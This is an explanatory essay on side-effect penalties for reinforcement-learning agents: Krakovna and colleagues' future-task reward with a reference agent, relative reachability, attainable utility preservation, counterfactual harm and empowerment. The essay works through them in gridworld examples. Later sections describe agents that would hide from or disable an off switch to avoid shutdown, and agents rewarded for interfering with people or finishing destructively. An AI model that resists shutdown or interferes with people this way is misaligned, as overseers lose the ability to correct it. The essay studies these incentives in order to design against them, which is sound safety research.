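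An agent can still interfere when its reward creates no interference incentive under this definition. Suppose a designer attempts a crude repair by adding a large bonus to the basic future-task reward, which the agent collects for as long as it has not moved. Without a task, the best policy is to stand still, so there is no interference incentive by the definition. Then the designer asks the agent to cross the room, for a reward large enough to make up for the lost bonus. Two routes take the same number of steps, and on one of them the agent can pick up the person's food as it passes. The agent loses the bonus on either route, so only the basic reward differs between them. With the values in the table, finishing with the food uneaten is worth $0.95\beta$, and finishing after the person has eaten it is worth $0.5\beta$. The agent therefore takes the food for any positive $\beta$.

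The opposite can also happen, where a reward fails the test but the agent leaves the food alone. Suppose the agent can reach its goal in four steps, just as the person finishes eating, or take the food first and reach the goal in six. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and the same future values, the total discounted values at the start are

- $0.656 + 0.655\beta$ for going straight to the goal,
- $0.531 + 0.95\beta$ for taking the food first.

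The agent takes the food only if $\beta$ is above about 0.42. Below that, it loses more from the delay than it gains from the food. But this threshold gives the designer little protection. The paper's rule is to choose the highest $\beta$ at which the agent still completes its task. Because the agent completes its task at every $\beta$, a designer who followed this rule would choose a value at which the agent interferes.

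Krakovna accepted Filan's objection. She called her definition a candidate that was "not quite right", though it was the best precise version she had found. She suggested that extending it to an agent with a task would require comparing a path to the goal that disturbs the food with one that doesn't, and relating each to what happens under the baseline. This would involve looking at particular features of the environment and the details of the task. She had tried to work out which incentives one would want in this case, but remembered making little progress.

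She also said that the definition doesn't quite work in stochastic environments. There, chance determines whether a person comes in to eat, so the baseline policy has no single outcome to compare with the agent's behaviour.

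## How a baseline policy removes the incentive to interfere

In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues had already informally described a remedy for the incentive to interfere, which was to compare the outcome with an imagined world where the agent did nothing. If a person would have eaten their food anyway, the food is gone in that world too, so the comparison doesn't count the loss against the agent. On AXRP, Krakovna traced this idea to Armstrong and Levinstein's work on low-impact AI.

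In the 2020 paper, the future-task reward compares the agent with a *reference agent*, an imagined second agent that has followed the baseline policy and then attempts the same future task. The agent gets credit for a future task only if the reference agent can complete it too.

### How the reference agent works

The paper's Algorithm 2 extends the simulations of Algorithm 1. Both agents start in the same state, $s'_0 = s_0$, and the reference agent takes one step of the baseline policy for every step the agent takes on its current task. After $T$ steps, the agent is in state $s_T$ and the reference agent is in state $s'_T$.

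1. It draws a future task $i$ at random according to $F$.
2. It simulates both agents following the best policy for task $i$, one from $s_T$ and the other from $s'_T$. If one of them reaches the goal state $g_i$ first, it waits there.
3. If both agents are in $g_i$ before the time limit, the program records a reward of 1, discounted for the number of steps this took. Otherwise it records 0.
4. It repeats the draw and the simulations, averages the results, multiplies the average by $\beta D(s_T)$ and adds this to the task reward.

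If the current task hasn't ended, the agent takes its next real action, the reference agent takes another step of the baseline policy, and the program repeats the procedure. The factor $D$ depends only on whether the agent's own state is terminal. (The printed version has the same inconsistency in its discounting as Algorithm 1.)

Since the reward comes only when the slower of the two has arrived, the value of a future task now depends on both states:

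$$V_i^*(s,s') = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s),\,N_i(s'))}\right].$$

In a deterministic environment the two goal distances are fixed numbers, and a larger distance means a smaller value. The formula then reduces to the smaller of the two separate values,

$$V_i^*(s,s') = \min\left(V_i^*(s),\,V_i^*(s')\right).$$

Suppose the reference agent is five steps from a goal and $\gamma = 0.9$. An agent three steps away has to wait for the reference agent, so it gets $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$ instead of $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$. An agent seven steps away gets $0.9^7 \approx 0.48$. The agent is penalized for being further from a goal than the reference agent but isn't rewarded for being closer. If the reference agent can't reach the goal at all, the task is worth 0 to the agent whatever it does, so it has no reason to keep that task possible.

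### Why the formula is right, and where it isn't

A value function has to satisfy the *Bellman equation*, which relates the value now to the value one step later. For two agents that have not both reached the goal, it is

$$V_i^*(s,s') = \gamma\,\max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}\left[V_i^*(u,u')\right],$$

where $u$ and $u'$ are the states of the two agents one step later. The future task ends when both have arrived, so the value there is simply 1. The agent chooses the action $a$, while the reference agent follows its own best policy for the task.

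Krakovna and colleagues state in Proposition 1 that the formula with the maximum satisfies this equation. In the deterministic case, we can check this directly. If both agents are in the goal state, both distances are 0 and the value is $\gamma^0 = 1$, as required. If they are $n$ and $n'$ steps away, each agent's best step reduces its distance by one, so the larger distance falls by one. Multiplying the next value by $\gamma$ then gives $\gamma^{\max(n,n')}$. If one agent is waiting at the goal, its distance stays at 0 and only the other's distance matters. No action can do better, because the agent can't arrive in fewer than $n$ steps and can't make the reference agent arrive sooner.

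The paper states the proposition for stochastic environments too, but there the proof has a gap. The proof assumes that the best policy for an agent on its own is also best for an agent that may have to wait. These policies can differ. In an invented example, a safe route to the goal takes three steps, and a risky shortcut takes one step but leaves the agent stuck 15 per cent of the time. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent on its own prefers the shortcut, which is worth $0.85 \times 0.9 = 0.765$, compared with $0.9^3 = 0.729$ for the safe route. But if the reference agent is certain to need three steps, arriving early has no benefit. The shortcut is then worth only $0.85 \times 0.729 \approx 0.62$, less than the safe route's 0.729.

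The formula gives 0.62 here because it uses goal distances under the policy that is best for an agent on its own, while the Bellman equation gives 0.729. Algorithm 2 simulates the shortcut, so its result matches the formula. It therefore computes a well-defined quantity, but not the highest value the agent could get. In a deterministic environment the two values are equal, because the shortest route is best in both cases.

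### The food and the vase again

In the food example, the food is on the plate in $x_0$ and the person has eaten it in $x_1$. The baseline policy lets the person eat, so the reference agent is in $x_1$ after the first step. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and equal probabilities, the future tasks now have these values.

| Agent | Reference agent | Goal $x_0$ | Goal $x_1$ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in $x_0$, keeping the food away | in $x_1$ | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
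| in $x_1$, after the person has eaten | in $x_1$ | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

The reference agent can't bring the food back, so the task of reaching $x_0$ is worth nothing to either agent. After the first reward, which both policies share, an agent that keeps the food away forever collects $0.405\beta$, down from $0.855\beta$ under the basic reward. An agent that follows the baseline still collects $0.45\beta$. In general, keeping the food away yields $\gamma^2\beta F(1)$ and following the baseline yields $\gamma\beta F(1)$, so letting the person eat is better for every discount factor below 1, provided that the future task might be to reach $x_1$.

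The same arithmetic applies if $x_0$ is a room where the wind is about to knock over a vase. A robot that catches the vase gets no reward for saving it and loses $0.045\beta$ for departing from the baseline. The reference agent removes the incentive for both welcome and unwelcome interference, so a designer who wants the robot to save vases has to include that in the task reward.

Removing the incentive to interfere requires both capping the value of each future task and having the reference agent follow the default course of events. In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) tried a variant that also takes the smaller of two values for each possible future, but compares the agent's final state with its starting state. In the food example, the food is on the plate at the start, so this comparison would give an average of 0.95 for keeping the food away and 0.45 for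 letting the person eat, and the incentive to interfere would remain.

Adding a baseline policy must not change the result in the vase example, where the agent walks around the vase. The example has three states: the start $S$, $I$ where the task is done and the vase is intact, and $B$ where the task is done and the vase is broken. If the baseline policy is to do nothing, the reference agent stays in $S$.

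| Agent's state | Goal $S$ | Goal $I$ | Goal $B$ | Average | Average under the basic reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $S$ | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.933 | 0.933 |
| $I$ | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.933 |
| $B$ | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.300 | 0.333 |

Breaking the vase still costs 0.6 compared with finishing in $I$, because the reference agent, standing in $S$ with an intact vase, can do all the tasks that need one. The total discounted values, with the same task rewards as before, are

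- $0.81 + 0.903\beta$ for going to $I$,
- $0.90 + 0.363\beta$ for going to $B$,
- $0.933\beta$ for staying in $S$ for ever.

The agent spares the vase once $\beta$ is above $1/6$, as under the basic reward. But it now does nothing if $\beta$ is above 27, whereas before it preferred finishing in $I$ to doing nothing at every $\beta$. This is because finishing the task takes it one step away from where the reference agent is, and it no longer gets credit for being closer to $I$. The useful range of $\beta$ is still very broad in this example, but an agent whose task takes it far from its starting point would lose more.

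### Why no policy beats the baseline

Proposition 2 generalises the food example. In any deterministic environment, no policy $\pi$ has a higher no-reward value than the baseline policy $\pi'$, so there is no interference incentive as the paper defines it. The proof comes down to a comparison at each step. Suppose that after $T$ steps the agent is $d_i$ steps away from goal $g_i$ and the reference agent is $d'_i$ steps away. Then

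$$
\begin{aligned}
r_{\text{aux}}(s_T,s'_T) &= \beta(1-\gamma)\sum_i F(i)\,\gamma^{\max(d_i,\,d'_i)}\\
&\le \beta(1-\gamma)\sum_i F(i)\,\gamma^{d'_i}\\
&= r_{\text{aux}}(s'_T,s'_T).
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line is the auxiliary reward, with $D = 1-\gamma$ and the deterministic value of each future task. The inequality holds because the larger of the two agents' distances is at least the reference agent's distance, and raising a number below 1 to a higher power makes it smaller. The third line follows because two agents in the same state are equally far from every goal.

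An agent that follows the baseline policy is always in the same state as the reference agent, so the third line is the reward it gets at step $T$. No policy yields a higher reward than this at any step, and adding up the discounted rewards gives $W_\pi(s_0) \le W_{\pi'}(s_0)$.

The inequality allows other policies to tie with the baseline, but ties are rare when every state is equally likely to be the goal. Whenever the agent and the reference agent are in different states, one possible future task is to reach the reference agent's current state. The agent is at least one step away from that goal, so it loses some reward.

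The baseline policy also removes an idle agent's incentive to move to the middle in the harmless case of the empty three-square corridor. Staying at the end still earns $0.903\beta$, but stepping to the middle and waiting there now earns $0.873\beta$, compared with $0.930\beta$ under the basic reward.

The last step of the proof requires the baseline policy to be deterministic, though this condition is unstated. If the policy chose its actions at random, an agent following it and the reference agent could choose differently and end up in different states, even in a deterministic environment. The usual baseline, doing nothing, meets the condition because it involves no random choices.

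### When the agent also has a task

Proposition 2 is about an agent without a task, so Filan's objection to the definition of interference still applies. But the new reward does well on the example where the old one failed. In that example, the agent could go straight to its goal or detour to take the food first, and under the old reward it took the food if $\beta$ was high enough.

With the reference agent, going straight to the goal still earns $0.656 + 0.655\beta$. Taking the food first earns $0.531 + 0.622\beta$, down from $0.531 + 0.95\beta$, because the food stops counting toward the reward once the person would have eaten it. The agent now leaves the food alone at every $\beta$.

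This isn't guaranteed. Suppose an agent normally stands in the house, but its current task keeps it in the garden until evening. In the afternoon someone locks the back door, which the agent can't unlock from either side. Half of the future tasks are indoors and half are in the garden. The reference agent is in the house, so it can now do only the indoor tasks, while the agent can do only the garden tasks. There is no task that both can do, so the auxiliary reward is 0.

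If the agent jams the lock, however, it can do all the tasks, including the half that the reference agent can do. Leaving discounting aside, this gives it $0.5\beta$ for stopping a person from locking their own door. The basic reward would also have given it an extra $0.5\beta$, so the reference agent doesn't reduce the incentive here. Without a task, the agent would have stayed in the house and had no such incentive, so the definition doesn't cover this case. Such cases arise when the task takes the agent to a place where an ordinary event affects it differently from the reference agent.

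### Ending the task early

The proof sets $D = 1-\gamma$ at every step, which assumes the agent never reaches a terminal state. But most tasks in the paper end, and $D$ is 1 in a terminal state. Krakovna and colleagues don't discuss whether Proposition 2 still holds in that case, but their formulas are enough to work it out.

Suppose that both agents can do every future task at steps 0 and 1, with an average value of 1, and that at step 2 the default course of events reduces this to 0.5, for instance because a person uses up some materials. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that follows the baseline and never ends its task collects

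$$\beta\left[0.1 \times (1 + 0.9) + 0.1 \times 0.5 \times (0.9^2 + 0.9^3 + \cdots)\right] = 0.595\beta.$$

If the agent can instead reach a terminal state at step 1 without losing any future value, it collects $0.1\beta$ at the start and $0.9\beta$ on ending, for a total of $\beta$. Ending the task fixes its score before the materials disappear. The baseline policy is then no longer the best policy for an agent without a task, so by the paper's definition there is an interference incentive, even though everything is deterministic.

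The incentive is often harmless, since designers usually want a task done quickly, and ending it early does nothing to the person. It becomes a problem when the quickest way to finish is destructive. In the same example, a careful route might finish at step 3, and a careless one at step 1 after breaking things so that the average falls to $v$. The careful route earns an auxiliary reward of $0.595\beta$, because the materials are gone by the time it finishes. The careless route earns $(0.1 + 0.9v)\beta$, which is more whenever $v$ is above 0.55. The agent can therefore destroy up to 45 per cent of the future value and still get a higher auxiliary reward than the careful route gives. If the person had used nothing up, the careful route would have earned $\beta$ and the careless one less, as intended.

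If following the baseline raises the future value, the agent has a reason to delay finishing. For example, if the average rises from 0.5 to 1 at step 2, ending at step 1 earns $0.5\beta$, while following the baseline earns $0.905\beta$. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues noticed a similar problem in their method, which gives the auxiliary reward only in terminal states. If the agent expects the future value to be negative, it can avoid the penalty by never finishing. They proved that the best policy still ends the task with certainty if there is no discounting, every step has a negative reward, and some policy can end the task from any state. That result doesn't apply to the future-task reward, which requires a discount factor below 1.

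A possible repair is to keep the reference agent running after the agent has finished, and to keep giving the agent a reward of $(1-\gamma)$ times the average at each later step. If nothing changes by default after the task ends, these rewards add up to the single reward they replace. If the person uses up the materials at step 2, the agent's score falls at step 2 whether or not the agent has finished. The proof of Proposition 2 would then also cover tasks that end. The program would have to simulate what happens after the episode ends, which the published algorithm doesn't do.

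### When chance decides what happens by default

The proof also requires a deterministic environment. Krakovna and colleagues explain why with the example of an agent that does nothing in a room with a vase, where a person walks in and knocks the vase over 10 per cent of the time. The agent should not stop the person when they would knock the vase over, and it should not break the vase itself when they wouldn't.

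The trouble arises because the reference agent is in a separate simulation with its own chance events. The person may knock over the vase in the real room but not in the simulated one, or the other way round. For a future task that needs an intact vase, the agent gets the reward only if both vases survive. Without discounting, the task has the following values.

| What the agent does | Separate chance events | Same chance events |
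|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ | 0.9 |
| Keeps the person away from the vase | $1 \times 0.9 = 0.9$ | 0.9 |
| Breaks the vase | 0 | 0 |

With separate chance events, the agent gains 0.09 by keeping the person away. The last step of the proof fails because an agent that follows the baseline policy no longer ends up in the same state as the reference agent. If the default course destroys something with probability $p$, the agent gains $(1-p) - (1-p)^2 = p(1-p)$ by preventing this. The gain is 0 in the deterministic cases, where the loss is impossible or certain, and greatest when $p = 1/2$.

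Averaging over the reference agent's possible outcomes doesn't remove the incentive to interfere. The intact-vase task is worth 0.9 to the reference agent on average, and the agent would receive the smaller of that average and its own value for the task. An idle agent would get 0.9 when its vase survives and 0 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.81 again, while an agent that blocks the person would get 0.9 every time.

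Chance also matters after the current task has ended, while the two simulated agents attempt the future task. Suppose an agent faces the door that opens half the time and otherwise stays shut for ever, and the goal is two steps away if it opens. The task is worth 0.405 to one agent. If both agents face such a door and the doors open independently, both get through only a quarter of the time and the value falls to 0.2025. An agent that wedges its own door open beforehand gets 0.405, because only the reference agent's door is still uncertain. The reward therefore favours making the agent's surroundings more predictable, which is close to the control of the environment that Krakovna warned about with the basic reward.

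### Using the same random seed

In an appendix, Krakovna and colleagues propose the solution suggested by the right-hand column of the table, which is to give the reference agent's simulation the same *random seed* as the agent's environment. A random seed is a number from which a program generates everything that looks random, so with the same seed, the person knocks over both vases or neither. An idle agent then scores 0.9, as does an agent that keeps the person away, so interfering brings no gain. With discounting, it brings a small loss, because when the reference agent's vase breaks, an agent whose vase is intact is further from the goal of having a broken vase.

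The paper therefore suggests refining the definition so that an interference incentive exists if, for a given seed, the baseline policy is not the best policy from the start. Fixing the seed makes the environment effectively deterministic, so Proposition 2 applies to each seed separately and therefore to the average over all seeds.

Even in a simulation, keeping random events the same across two runs takes some care. Many programs draw their random numbers in order from a single list. If the agent's action uses up a number in one run, the person's behaviour in that run depends on the next number, and the two runs diverge even though they began with the same seed. To prevent this, the programmer has to tie each random number to a particular event, such as whether the person stumbles at step 5.

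*Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* (2024) uses fixed seeds for a related purpose, to measure how much a disturbance harms an agent's performance. Outside a simulation, no one can observe the same case both with and without an intervention, which statisticians call the fundamental problem of causal inference. In a deterministic simulation with fixed seeds, the undisturbed runs show what would have happened to the disturbed agents without the disturbance.

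A household robot's environment has no random seed to fix, so once a person has walked through the room, nobody can replay the same morning with the robot standing idle. According to the paper's own appendix, it is unclear how to apply the proposal outside simulated environments, and Krakovna called the proposal "not very satisfying" on AXRP.

One NeurIPS reviewer objected that Krakovna and colleagues' method works only in deterministic environments. According to the conference's summary of the reviews, their reply satisfied the reviewers who had raised this and similar concerns. The published paper still lists the stochastic case as an open problem.

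### Comparing probabilities

To account for chance, some later researchers compare the probabilities of outcomes with and without the agent, while others try to hold random events fixed without using a random seed.

In a chaotic environment, where small disturbances grow, any action makes the future differ from a single baseline trajectory, so a penalty for such differences discourages the agent from moving even when moving does no harm. Lindner and colleagues therefore suggest comparing the probability of each state given the agent's actions with its probability under the baseline. They credit the underlying argument to Armstrong and Levinstein, and in 2021 they knew of no method that had implemented this comparison.

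Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) had already used a comparison of this kind for testing in *SafeLife 1.0*, a set of gridworlds in which patterns of cells grow and die by the rules of Conway's Game of Life. Some levels contain *spawners*, which create new cells at random. To score an agent's side effects, their program runs the world for 1,000 more steps after the agent stops, and does the same for a copy in which the agent never acted. It then compares how often each square contains each type of cell in the two worlds. The score is the earth-mover distance, roughly the least amount of moving needed to turn one pattern of averages into the other.

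Even without an agent, two copies of a level with spawners differ by about 10 per cent of the average number of randomly changing cells, and the difference shrinks as the program samples more states. Wainwright and Eckersley intended the score only for testing, because an agent trained on it could learn to satisfy the test without learning to avoid side effects in general. They also warned that measures based on reaching particular states run into difficulty in levels with spawners, because almost every state the agent visits is unique.

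Penalising differences in probability from the baseline discourages interfering in the vase example. An idle agent leaves a 10 per cent chance of a broken vase, the same as the baseline, while an agent that keeps the person away reduces it to 0. But an agent could keep the person away and then break the vase itself 10 per cent of the time. The probability would match the baseline, so the agent would avoid the penalty despite interfering and causing damage.

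*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which is about pricing the risks of actions such as payments and database writes, also defines side effects through probabilities. An action counts as a side effect if, compared with doing nothing, it changes the probabilities of the next state of an external system listed in a contract, and the agent can't freely and immediately reverse the change. This definition works in a stochastic environment, but because it compares probabilities one step ahead, it doesn't establish whether a particular loss would have happened anyway.

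### Holding chance fixed without a seed

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives a medical example of what probabilities leave out. Half of all patients with a disease die if untreated. One treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover on their own. Another cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Both have a recovery rate of 80 per cent, but only the second kills people who would have lived without treatment. These people make up 10 per cent of all patients, because half would have recovered untreated and the treatment kills 20 per cent of that half.

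Richens and colleagues separate the two treatments using a *structural causal model*, in which each outcome is a fixed function of its causes and some unobserved noise. Changing the action while keeping the noise the same shows what would have happened to the same patient, so the noise plays the same role as the random seed. They define harm as the expected loss compared with a default action, counting only cases in which the person would have been better off under the default. The comparison with the reference agent is also one-sided, because the agent loses by falling behind the reference agent but gains nothing by doing better.

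Under this definition, the agent does no harm by standing idle or by keeping the person away from the vase. It does harm if it keeps the person away but breaks the vase itself 10 per cent of the time. If when it breaks the vase is independent of what the person would have done, the probability that it breaks a vase that would otherwise have survived is $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$.

Richens and colleagues tested their approach on choosing drug doses, using a dose-response model learned from randomised trial data. It found doses that were much less harmful than those chosen by average treatment effect, without making the drug less effective. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) estimates what would have happened under different actions in a stochastic gridworld. It draws 100 samples of the random events that may have occurred, given what actually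 happened, and subtracts the observed total reward from the estimated total. The method explains past events and doesn't train an agent to avoid side effects, but it shows how a program could estimate a baseline trajectory without access to the seed.

Both methods depend on a causal model, and observations can't fully determine one. Suppose many trials show that the vase breaks 10 per cent of the time, whether the robot vacuums the room or stands idle. The vase may break on the same occasions either way, in which case vacuuming does no harm. Or vacuuming may save the vase whenever the person would have broken it, but break it on a different 10 per cent of occasions. Both possibilities fit the trials, but the probability that the robot breaks a vase that would have survived is 0 in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

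Richens and colleagues show how to calculate an upper bound on harm when the causal model is unknown. In this example the bound is 0.1, so a designer who penalised this bound to be safe would penalise the robot for vacuuming even if it had never touched the vase.

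## Relation to relative reachability and attainable utility preservation

The reference agent makes the future-task reward similar to two older penalties for side effects. Krakovna and colleagues introduced relative reachability in 2018, and Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed attainable utility preservation (AUP) in *Conservative Agency* (2019). Both penalties compare what the agent can still do with what it could have done by default, and both leave the designer to set a weight.

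### Relative reachability

As before, $R(x;y)$ is the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$. If the agent is in state $s$ and the baseline policy would have led to state $s'$, the relative reachability penalty is

$$d_{\text{RR}}(s;s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{y\in\mathcal{S}} \max\left(R(s';y) - R(s;y),\,0\right).$$

For each state $y$, the formula measures how much harder $y$ is to reach from the agent's position than it would have been by default. If $y$ is easier to reach, this amount is 0. The penalty is the average of these amounts, and the agent receives the task reward minus $\beta$ times the penalty.

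In the earlier three-state room, the vase is intact in $S$ and $I$ and broken in $B$. If the default is to stay in $S$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the penalties are as follows.

| Agent's state | Average loss | Average change, counting gains | Future-task average with a reference agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $S$ | 0 | 0 | 0.933 |
| $I$ | 0.033 | 0.067 | 0.900 |
| $B$ | 0.633 | 0.667 | 0.300 |

The second column is the relative reachability penalty. The second and last columns sum to 0.933 in every row, so in this room subtracting the penalty differs from adding the future-task reward only by a constant.

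### Attainable utility preservation

AUP replaces states with reward functions. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \ldots, R_N$, and the program learns a value $Q_i(s,a)$ for each. This is the most discounted reward the agent could collect under $R_i$ if it took action $a$ now and acted as well as possible afterwards. With $\varnothing$ for the action of doing nothing, the penalty is

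$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|,$$

and the agent maximises

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\text{Scale}(s)}.$$

The weight $\lambda$ corresponds to $\beta$. The scale is usually the sum of the values $Q_i(s,\varnothing)$, so the penalty is a proportion of what the agent could attain after idling for one step. Without this scaling, multiplying the auxiliary rewards by ten would multiply the penalty by ten.

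Turner and colleagues think of design as a repeated game in which people give the agent a reward function, notice mistakes and correct the function. Damage done under the wrong reward function may make the right one impossible to satisfy. The agent can't know the right one in advance, but a single side effect can interfere with many goals, as spilled paint does with every goal that needs a clean floor. An agent that stays able to pursue many goals therefore probably stays able to pursue the right one. The auxiliary functions need not resemble the right reward function. In their experiments, each one gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1. They used 30 by default, and as few as five were enough to make the agent careful.

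AUP and the future-task reward treat the end of a task differently. In AUP, the auxiliary goals belong to the same episode as the current task, so ending the episode reduces all their values to 0. The penalty then equals the scale, and an agent that gets a reward of 1 for reaching its goal keeps only $1-\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is above 1, the agent never finishes, however harmless the route. Under the future-task reward, the later tasks begin when the current one ends, so finishing doesn't prevent them.

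### Whether gains count

In a revision of the 2018 paper, written after AUP appeared, Krakovna and colleagues pointed out that both penalties have the form

$$\sum_x w_x\, f\left(V_x(s') - V_x(s)\right),$$

where $x$ ranges over the things worth preserving, $V_x$ is how well the agent can attain each of them, $w_x$ is a weight, and $f$ turns a difference into a penalty. Relative reachability uses states for $x$ and counts only losses, with $f(d) = \max(d,0)$. AUP uses reward functions and counts every change, with $f(d) = |d|$. A designer can choose $x$ and $f$ separately.

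Turner and colleagues describe relative reachability as a special case of AUP. This is exact only if AUP uses one auxiliary reward function per state, which gives a reward of 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, and the agent can collect that reward only once per episode. AUP must also ignore gains in attainable utility.

They count gains to discourage the agent from avoiding shutdown. Suppose people are about to switch the agent off to correct its reward function. If it hides, it can still pursue all its auxiliary goals, whereas by default it could pursue none. A penalty on losses alone is then 0, and the task reward gives the agent a reason to hide. A penalty on all changes is large because every auxiliary value is far above its default.

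Krakovna and colleagues tested penalties based on reachability and on attainable utility in a gridworld where the agent could disable its off switch. With a baseline of doing nothing from the start, agents penalized only for losses in either measure disabled the switch, while agents penalized for every change left it alone. The result did not carry over to another gridworld, where interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode.

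The future-task reward with a reference agent also counts only losses, so it should have the same weakness. If the reference agent is switched off by default, it can't do any future tasks, and the agent loses nothing by staying on. The only exception is a future task whose goal is to be switched off, and that task has a tiny weight when every state is equally likely to be the goal.

Counting gains also gives the agent a stronger reason not to interfere. In the food example, the food is on the plate in $x_0$ and the person has eaten it in $x_1$, which is the default. An agent that keeps the food away can reach $x_0$ with value 1 instead of 0, and $x_1$ with value 0.9 instead of 1. The average loss is 0.05, but the average change is 0.55. A small task reward could outweigh a penalty based on the loss, leading the agent to take the food on its way. A penalty based on the change is eleven times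 as large, so it is harder to outweigh.

However, the agent receives the same penalty of 0.55 for catching a vase that the wind has knocked over. In general, a penalty on every change discourages repairs, inventions and other improvements, which Krakovna and colleagues gave as its main drawback.

| | Relative reachability | AUP | Future-task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent preserves | Reachability of every state | Attainable reward under a chosen set of functions | Value of possible future tasks |
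| Point of comparison | State reached under the baseline | Doing nothing for one step | Reference agent |
| Treatment of gains | Ignores them | Penalises them | Ignores them |
| Reason for the formula | Intuition, checked on examples | Keeping many goals attainable should include the right one | People may want other things done later |

### Deriving the equivalence

According to Krakovna and colleagues, the future-task reward with a reference agent creates the same incentives as relative reachability in deterministic environments. Suppose the agent is $n$ steps from a goal and the reference agent is $n'$ steps away. The relative reachability penalty for that goal is

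$$\max\left(0,\,\gamma^{n'} - \gamma^{n}\right) = \gamma^{n'} - \min\left(\gamma^{n},\gamma^{n'}\right).$$

Both sides are 0 if the agent is at least as close as the reference agent, and $\gamma^{n'} - \gamma^n$ otherwise. The minimum on the right is the value of the future task, so the reward is $\gamma^{n'}$ minus the penalty. The term $\gamma^{n'}$ depends only on the reference agent.

Write $\bar V'_T$ for the average of $\gamma^{n'}$ over all goals at step $T$, and $d_T$ for the relative reachability penalty at that step. The auxiliary reward is then

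$$r_{\text{aux}} = \beta D(s_T)\left(\bar V'_T - d_T\right).$$

The reference agent follows the baseline policy whatever the real agent does, so $\bar V'_T$ is a fixed number for each $T$. If the task never ends, $D$ is always $1-\gamma$, and the terms in $\bar V'_T$ add up to the same total for every policy. They don't affect which policy is best, and only the penalty remains.

Most tasks end, however, and the agent chooses when. If it finishes at step $n$, the terms in $\bar V'_T$ contribute

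$$K_n = \beta\left[(1-\gamma)\sum_{T=0}^{n-1}\gamma^T\,\bar V'_T + \gamma^n\,\bar V'_n\right].$$

Subtracting this from the same expression for $n+1$ gives

$$K_{n+1} - K_n = \beta\gamma^{n+1}\left(\bar V'_{n+1} - \bar V'_n\right).$$

If the reference agent's prospects never change, as when it stands still in a room where nothing else moves, this difference is 0 and the equivalence is exact. If those prospects are about to fall, the agent gains by finishing before they do, because the term at each step depends only on $n'$ but the agent controls how many steps are counted.

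This is why, in the earlier example of a person who uses up materials at step 2, the future-task reward could favour a careless route that finished at step 1 and reduced the average future value to $v$. The relative reachability penalty with the same factor $D$ is zero for the careful route and $0.9(1-v)\beta$ for the careless route, so the auxiliary term always favours the careful route.

The penalty version also keeps the guarantee against interference when tasks can end, because an agent that follows the baseline policy incurs a penalty of 0, the lowest possible. But its own flaw is that it gives an agent that has caused damage a reason to delay finishing until the same damage would have happened by default. An agent that destroys the person's materials at step 1 incurs a penalty of $0.45\beta$ if it finishes immediately, but only $0.045\beta$ if it waits until step 2, when the materials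 would have been gone anyway.

Continuing the comparison with the reference agent after the task has ended, as suggested earlier, removes both problems. The terms in $\bar V'_T$ then cover every step for every policy, so their total is constant and the two methods are equivalent again.

Relative reachability as published in 2018 has no factor $D$, so it applies the full penalty at every step until the episode ends. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a task of ten steps, the penalty for breaking the vase at step 1 is about 17 times the penalty for breaking it at step 10, though the vase is broken afterwards in both cases. With the factor $D$, the ratio is about 2.6, which comes only from discounting over nine steps. The revised paper also recommended a stepwise baseline, so the equivalence applies only when both methods use the same reference state.

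The methods also differ in how they treat random events. When both agents face a door that may stay shut for ever, relative reachability compares two equal averages and gives a penalty of 0. The agent therefore gains nothing by wedging its own door open, whereas it would gain under the future-task reward. But both methods have trouble with the person who knocks over a vase 10 per cent of the time. If random events are drawn separately in the two simulations, relative reachability gives an idle agent an expected penalty of 0.09 for the vase task, which the agent can avoid by keeping the person away.

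### What the derivation adds

Krakovna said on AXRP that the three methods are "different variations of the same idea". She said the 2020 paper tried to give existing concepts a better theoretical foundation and didn't introduce a new method. Relative reachability had seemed intuitively right to her but somewhat ad hoc, because she had written down a formula and asserted that it measured impact. She found it reassuring that starting from a sequence of tasks led back to nearly the same formula.

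The reassurance is only partial, because the sequence of tasks alone leads to the basic reward, which encourages interference. Krakovna and colleagues added the reference agent to remove that incentive. Their formula is also not the only one that meets the requirement that an agent without a task should follow the baseline policy. A penalty on every change, measured from the same reference state, meets this requirement too, because it is 0 for an agent that follows the baseline and never negative for any other. It also leads to better behavior around an off switch.

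The description of the future task favours counting only losses, because the agent gets credit if both it and the reference agent succeed, and nothing extra for surpassing the reference agent. The theory gives no reason to prefer that rule to a designer who cares more about shutdown than about later tasks. The derivation does supply the factor $D$, a meaning for the weight $\beta$ and a precise definition of interference, all of which the older penalties lacked.

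### Empowerment

Empowerment also measures an agent's options, but it doesn't identify which ones the agent has. It is the greatest possible mutual information between the agent's actions and the future state, or the most someone could learn about the actions by observing the resulting state. In a deterministic environment, empowerment over a fixed number of steps is the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach in that many steps.

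An agent that maximised empowerment would avoid irreversible damage but would also interfere with anyone who reduced its options. Krakovna and colleagues considered whether penalising only a fall in empowerment below its baseline level could fix this, but found that such a penalty would miss some side effects. For example, an agent could take the sushi off a conveyor belt and put a vase in its place. By default, the sushi disappears and the vase survives, but after the swap the sushi remains and the vase breaks. The agent can no longer reach states with an intact vase but can now reach states with uneaten sushi, so its empowerment may not change.

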